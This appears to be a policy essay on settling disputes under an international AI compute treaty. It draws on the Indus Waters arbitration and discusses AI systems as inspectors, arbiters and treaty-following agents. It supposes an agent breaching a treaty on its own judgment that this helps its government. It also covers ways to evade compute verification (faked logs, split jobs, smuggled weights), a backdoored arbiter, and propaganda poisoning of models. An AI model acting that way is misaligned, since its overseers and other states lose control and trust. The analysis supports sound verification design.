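The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 lets India build certain hydroelectric plants on rivers that flow into Pakistan, within limits on their design. A neutral expert decides technical differences and a court of arbitration decides other disputes. Pakistan objected to two Indian plants and at first asked for an expert, but in August 2016 it asked for a court instead. India wanted the expert. The World Bank, which helps appoint both, had no power to choose between them. It paused both requests that December and let both go ahead in 2022. According to Geo News' *The Hague court orders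 India to uphold Indus Water Treaty with Pakistan* (2026), the expert should finish in July 2027, almost eleven years after Pakistan asked for the court.

India has never taken part in the court's proceedings. It says technical questions should go to the expert first, according to Free Press Journal's *India Rejects Hague Arbitration Award, Insists Indus Waters Treaty Remains Suspended* (2026). An AI agreement could avoid some of this conflict by having one official decide within a few days which forum hears a case, and by making the other forum wait.

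Engineering questions under the Indus Waters Treaty are also political. In May 2026 the court ruled on "maximum pondage", roughly how much water a plant may store to run its turbines. Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan wins key Procedural Ruling against India in Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) calls the issue technical but highly sensitive. Pakistan fears the dams will reduce the flow of a river system that feeds 80% of its irrigated farmland.

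Experts on AI would have similar trouble if they had to estimate training compute from a site's electricity use. In 30 days, 2,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, could perform at most 5.2 × 10^24 operations. If the experts assume the chips averaged 15% of top speed, the total is 7.8 × 10^23, which is within a limit of 10^24. If they assume 40%, it is 2.1 × 10^24, more than double the limit. A and B should agree on how to choose the percentage before either of them knows whom it will help.

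The court found a sensible way to work alongside the expert. On 31 August 2026, it told India not to pour concrete above certain levels on the dam wall and power intake of one plant until 90 days after the expert's decision (Latif, 2026, *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan*). It refused several other restrictions Pakistan had requested. A similar order in an AI case might freeze a disputed model but let the rest of the data centre keep operating.

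India says the order will have no effect on its projects. It suspended the treaty in April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and accuses Pakistan of supporting terrorism, which Pakistan denies. Daily Sabah's *Int'l panel rules India to comply with water-sharing with Pakistan* reports the court's finding that even if the accusation were true, Pakistan would not have breached the water treaty, which doesn't deal with terrorism. That is a reasonable answer to the legal question, but it doesn't address the dispute that led India to suspend the treaty. A crisis over Taiwan could similarly lead a country to suspend an agreement on AI.

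### An accusation from start to finish

This time A is the accuser. A and B have agreed on a limit of 10^24 operations, and B has declared a data centre with 2,000 chips. A's satellites show the site working at full power throughout April, and a spy reports that engineers there were training a new model. B has declared no training run and says the chips were running an existing model, which the draft by Scher and colleagues would permit. At a typical 40% of top speed, the site could have done about twice the limit in a month, so B had the capacity to break the rule. But running an existing model could also have kept the site at full power.

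During days 1 to 5, only A and B can settle the case, through talks. A names the site and the month but not its source. If such a narrow question would expose the spy, A can ask about several sites over a longer period. As soon as A gives notice, B has to keep all its records and models, and cameras record anyone carrying equipment out. Ordinary work continues, but B must stop any illegal run still under way, as the draft by Scher and colleagues also requires. The danger is that the notice warns B, and someone could then carry out a copy of a model in a pocket. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at a common level of precision, which fits on a small drive.

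Mediation runs from day 6 to day 10. A might show the mediator part of the spy's report, and the mediator could then tell B only that the accusation looks serious. A may well trust nobody with the report, so either side should be able to skip this stage. The duty to keep records still applies.

From day 11 to day 25, three engineers from a standing board decide only whether B's explanation accounts for the work the chips did. Their decision is binding. Testing B's explanation is easier than proving that B trained a model, because the explanation is a specific claim. The engineers rerun a random sample of the work in the site's log and check whether the outputs match.

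An illegal run of 10^24 operations would have taken about 48% of the month's chip-hours, so about 48% of the log would have to be false. If the engineers check 20 random hours of chip time, the chance that none of them has a false entry is 0.52^20, or about two in a million. This assumes that a false entry always fails the test and that B locked the log at the time, for instance with cryptographic commitments. Otherwise B could run the old model afterwards and write a convincing log.

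B shows its records and the existing model only to the board's sealed computers, and A learns only the answer. Without a reliable log, the experts would have to use weaker evidence. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the size of a job would identify training, because a government that controls the site can break a large job into small ones. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, detects hidden training from a chip's electric current, but the method relies on recordings of permitted work and can fail if the operator corrupts them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that power readings can also mislead, because other programs can produce the same pattern as training. Combining several checks should help, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds it largely unclear how to do so without creating new weak points.

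The experts may be unable to answer because the log is missing. The treaty should make a missing log a breach in itself, or B would have a reason to lose its records. If the log is sound, the experts clear the site. Either the spy was wrong or B used a different site, and A should need new evidence before it can accuse B of using the same site again.

Days 26 to 40 are set aside for a tribunal, which is necessary only if A and B disagree about what the facts mean. Suppose the old model spent April generating training text for a new one. Judges would decide whether that work counts towards the limit. They would rely on the experts' findings and publish their reasons without revealing technical secrets. Any disputed model would stay in sealed storage in the meantime. The judges could still get it wrong if the treaty doesn't cover synthetic data.

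If the ruling goes against B, the two governments negotiate the consequences from day 41 to day 55, within limits that the treaty sets. They might agree that B will delete the new model and accept extra inspectors. If they can't agree, the site shuts down for six months. The shutdown gives B a reason to settle, and its fixed length stops A from keeping the site closed for ever by refusing every offer.

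The process takes 55 days, which is quick for a treaty, but if A thinks B is about to gain a decisive lead, it might sabotage the site in the first week. B might also refuse to let the engineers in. The treaty could treat a refusal as a failure to account for the chips, so that countries selling B chips and chipmaking equipment would have a finding to act on by day 25. They would still have to decide whether to give up the sales.

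## Whether AI systems could serve as the neutral party

Governments that won't show their secrets to a foreign judge or inspector might show them to an AI system that both sides had examined first. People have proposed three uses for AI in disputes between states. An AI inspector would read secret data and report only whether a government had broken the rules. An AI arbiter would decide what an agreement means. Governments could also use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that refuse any order that would breach a treaty, which would prevent some disputes.

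### An inspector that can only answer yes or no

Scher and Thiergart describe a way for B to check how A uses its models without seeing the data. B writes a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and A runs it on all of the models' inputs and outputs. A can check that the classifier sends B only "permitted" or "not permitted". A multinational committee, working on computers with no outside connection, could then examine whatever the classifier flags.

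*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general version. The parties agree in advance on a model, its exact instructions, the data it may receive and the answers it may give. For example, two millionaires who want to know which is richer could each give the model their net worth, and it could answer only "first" or "second". Cryptography can already solve that problem, but it can't yet handle a question like whether 10,000 pages of research notes describe a banned technique. The model must also retain no information from one case to the next. In one imagined set-up, engineers would X-ray the hardware to compare it with its blueprints and run it inside a cage that blocks radio signals.

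Even one-word answers reveal a lot if B can ask enough questions. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility from about a million (2^20), so a treaty would need to fix the questions and limit how often B can ask them.

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built a prototype that runs a language model inside secure hardware, which hides the data even from the computer's owner. The model could still repeat secrets in its answers, so they also trained it to resist requests for secrets and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. They report that leaks became negligible and that the model's performance on other tasks fell by less than 6 percentage points.

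But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the design doesn't cover side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes. China would probably not trust an Intel or Nvidia chip with its most sensitive research, and the United States would feel the same about a Chinese one. A jointly built data centre would help, but the two countries would still need chips from a manufacturer they both trust.

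If the AI inspector reports a breach, A can say that the inspector misread the notes, and nobody can check without reading them. Shumailov and colleagues accept that a model can't offer the mathematical guarantees of cryptography. The inspector's report is therefore a good reason to send in the committee, but it is a poor basis for a verdict.

### An arbiter chosen before the dispute

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) is about which deals people should make before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining an overwhelming lead. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country values every tenfold increase equally, this gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would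 much prefer to agree on 5,000 each. Once one country has a 99% chance of winning, it will demand at least 91% of the total. The deal is therefore easiest to make early, when the parties know least about the disputes it will cause.

Forethought discusses AI arbiters mainly for private deals. Two people would choose a developer they both roughly trust, the wording of a question, and the date when a future model will answer it. The model would first have to pass agreed tests of fairness and rigour. It could decide for either side or cancel the deal. This is a version of O'Keefe's plan to leave some decisions until later. The two people would still bargain over the model and the wording, but before either knew whom the answer would help.

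States could ask an AI arbiter to decide a question such as whether text that one model writes for another counts towards a training limit. The arbiter would have no personal ties to either government, and both could study its biases by giving it thousands of practice cases. But they can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so choosing a future model would amount to choosing its developer, which is probably one of the companies that the agreement restricts.

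### How AI models have decided legal questions

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges had shown the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make the model act more like a human judge, but none worked.

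In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described another experiment, in which human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner still opposes replacing judges with AI, partly because a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its decision.

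An AI judge that sticks to the text might avoid complaints like those the United States has made about the WTO's appeal judges. But consistency is less useful when the text has a gap, for example if a limit doesn't mention synthetic data.

Different models can also disagree sharply. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports 158,388 decisions by five models on whether someone should break a contract to take a better offer while fully compensating the other side. GPT-5 always advised breaking it, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Telling a model to act as the client's lawyer raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate by 24 percentage points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.

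All the models correctly calculated when a breach would be profitable, so the disagreement probably came from their values, and more capable models might disagree just as much. Rizner, who works for a company that sells legal software, suggests that parties name a "model of record" in the contract. The experiment tested advice about a future breach, so it doesn't show how much the models would differ in judging a past one.

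Models have also had trouble with the ordinary meaning of legal language. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compares their answers with people's answers to similar questions and finds at best a moderate correlation. This is a problem for treaties, because interpreting them starts with ordinary meaning.

These experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so the results probably understate what current ones can do. None of them involved two governments trying to win. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), the largest trial in real courts, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to an AI assistant with training tailored to it, the assistant with general training, or no assistant. Judges who got the tailored training were more likely to use the assistant. This is evidence about AI helping human judges, which governments would find easier to accept than AI replacing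 them.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

States and companies can act only through agents, and O'Keefe argues that AI agents with no commitment to the law would undermine agreements. Suppose two AI companies agree to share their profits and follow common safety rules. One company's agent could secretly earn money and send it straight to the shareholders, bypassing the company, and the other company would then struggle to claim its share. If each company fears this, they may never sign the agreement.

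As a remedy, O'Keefe proposes that both companies use only agents that obey the law and treat the agreement as binding, and that they let a neutral inspector check those agents. If the companies later had a legal dispute, neither could use AI that the other couldn't access.

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, applies this idea to states. Each government's AI agents would follow its instructions except where doing so would breach a particular treaty. An agent that was loyal to its government but indifferent to the law might break a treaty without being told to, because it judged that this would help. Other governments couldn't easily tell whether the breach had been ordered, and might assume it had. Such agents would also be less likely than human officials to refuse orders on moral grounds or to become whistleblowers.

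Before acting, a treaty-following agent might go through these steps:

1. It identifies any terms of the treaty that the action might breach.
2. It works out what those terms could plausibly mean.
3. If the meaning is still unclear, it consults other international law and the rulings of any tribunal attached to the treaty.
4. It estimates the chance of a breach and compares it with the risk that the treaty allows.
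5. If the chance is too high, it refuses and looks for a lawful alternative.

For the second and third steps, the agent could use the rules in Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which most states accept as binding custom. Suppose a treaty bans "training" a model with more than 10^24 operations. An official in A asks an agent to carry out a run of 8.4 × 10^23, after an older model has spent 8 × 10^23 writing the training text. The agent might reason like this:

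| What the rules tell it to consider | What it might find |
|---|---|
| The ordinary meaning of the words | "Training" usually means adjusting a model, so writing text doesn't count |
| The treaty's object and purpose | The preamble gives the aim as preventing dangerously capable models, which suggests that it does count |
| The context, including annexes | An annex lists text generation separately from training, which favours A |
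| Later agreements and practice | Both states have included such text in their past reports, which counts against A |
| Other international law that binds both states | Nothing relevant |
| Negotiating records, if the meaning is still unclear | The drafters discussed the question and left it open |

If the agent put the chance of a breach at 40% and the treaty allowed at most 5%, it would refuse and might suggest a smaller run. Even 5% could be too high for serious obligations. An agent that took 1,000 actions, each with a 5% chance of being a breach, would commit 50 breaches on average.

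There is some evidence that models can do this kind of work. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, AI-written arguments submitted anonymously to the 2025 Jessup competition, a prestigious international law contest, got average to superior scores, though judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. More worryingly, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that the models they tested could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law but didn't follow it. The models relied on sources such as reports by non-profit groups instead of evidence of what states do.

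A government could mislead the AI agents by filling the internet with its own version of how states have applied the treaty. A pro-Russian network has published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models, and tests found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. The agents could guard against this by consulting only an authenticated record of each state's practice.

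Each government will also want its agents to choose whichever defensible reading of a term suits it. A's agents might then carry out the run in the example, while B's would have refused the same order. The two governments would have a longer written record but would again be disputing what the term means.

### Why the agents would still need a tribunal

This is one reason *Treaty-Following AI* also discusses special courts and arbitral bodies. States can agree on special meanings for terms and their own rules of interpretation, and can write far longer and more detailed treaties than people would want to read, but these treaties still can't cover every situation. A human tribunal could fill the gaps, and agents on both sides would follow its rulings. The tribunal would also make an agent less likely to act on a strange legal theory of its own.

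The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases before a dispute arises, and the agents could apply those rulings immediately. This would partly solve the problem of judgments that arrive after a training run has finished. But if the rulings moved too far from what the states intended, they would change the behaviour of all the states' agents at once, and the states might leave the treaty.

An agent might also reason that the treaty binds only states, and therefore not the agent itself. *Treaty-Following AI* recommends treating whatever an agent does as an act of the state that uses it, so that a government couldn't escape responsibility by blaming its software.

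Treaty-following agents would mainly prevent violations that a government didn't intend. If A wants to cheat, it can use an ordinary agent in a hidden data centre, or divide an illegal project among several agents so that each part looks lawful on its own. B would need to verify which agents A was using, which requires much of the same access and equipment as verifying a compute limit.

### Whether either side could trust the machine

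A developer could give an arbiter a hidden loyalty, for instance by training it to favour one country whenever a certain phrase appears in the case file. Practice cases wouldn't reveal this unless one happened to include the phrase. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already checked the model for such backdoors. The two states could instead each supply a model and accept a ruling only when both models agree, leaving the rest to human judges. A hidden loyalty in one model could then block a ruling but couldn't decide one. However, either state could use its model as a veto.

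Both governments would probably insist on examining a shared AI arbiter's weights and software. But a government with a copy could test its arguments on the model before submitting them, which it can't do with a human judge. If each version of a bad argument has an independent 1% chance of fooling the model, trying 300 versions gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The treaty could reduce this risk by approving several models and choosing one at random after both sides had submitted their arguments. Access also has a benefit, because it would make rulings easier to predict, which encourages settlement.

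Asking an AI system to decide whether AI systems are too dangerous is somewhat circular. If nobody can be sure that advanced models are safe, the parties can't be sure that an advanced arbiter is honest. They could use an older, weaker model that they understand better, but lawyers with much stronger AI might be able to mislead it. The problem is most serious for broad questions, such as whether a new kind of model poses an unreasonable risk. It is less serious for narrow ones, such as whether a log matches a declared workload, because people can check a sample of the answers.

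States would also have little more reason to obey an AI arbiter than a court. A losing government could say that someone had hacked the model, and other governments might find that easier to believe than an accusation of bias against five respected judges. But an AI arbiter could rule within hours and at little cost, which would help a small country that can't afford a long case.

Forethought suggests using AI for enforcement too. Each power could install systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the deal, or the two could jointly build an AI-controlled military force. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mix of such methods could keep a deal in force, but admits that leaders might find them too strange and untested. Leaders would also have to give up far more control than they would by accepting a court, whose rulings they could still ignore.
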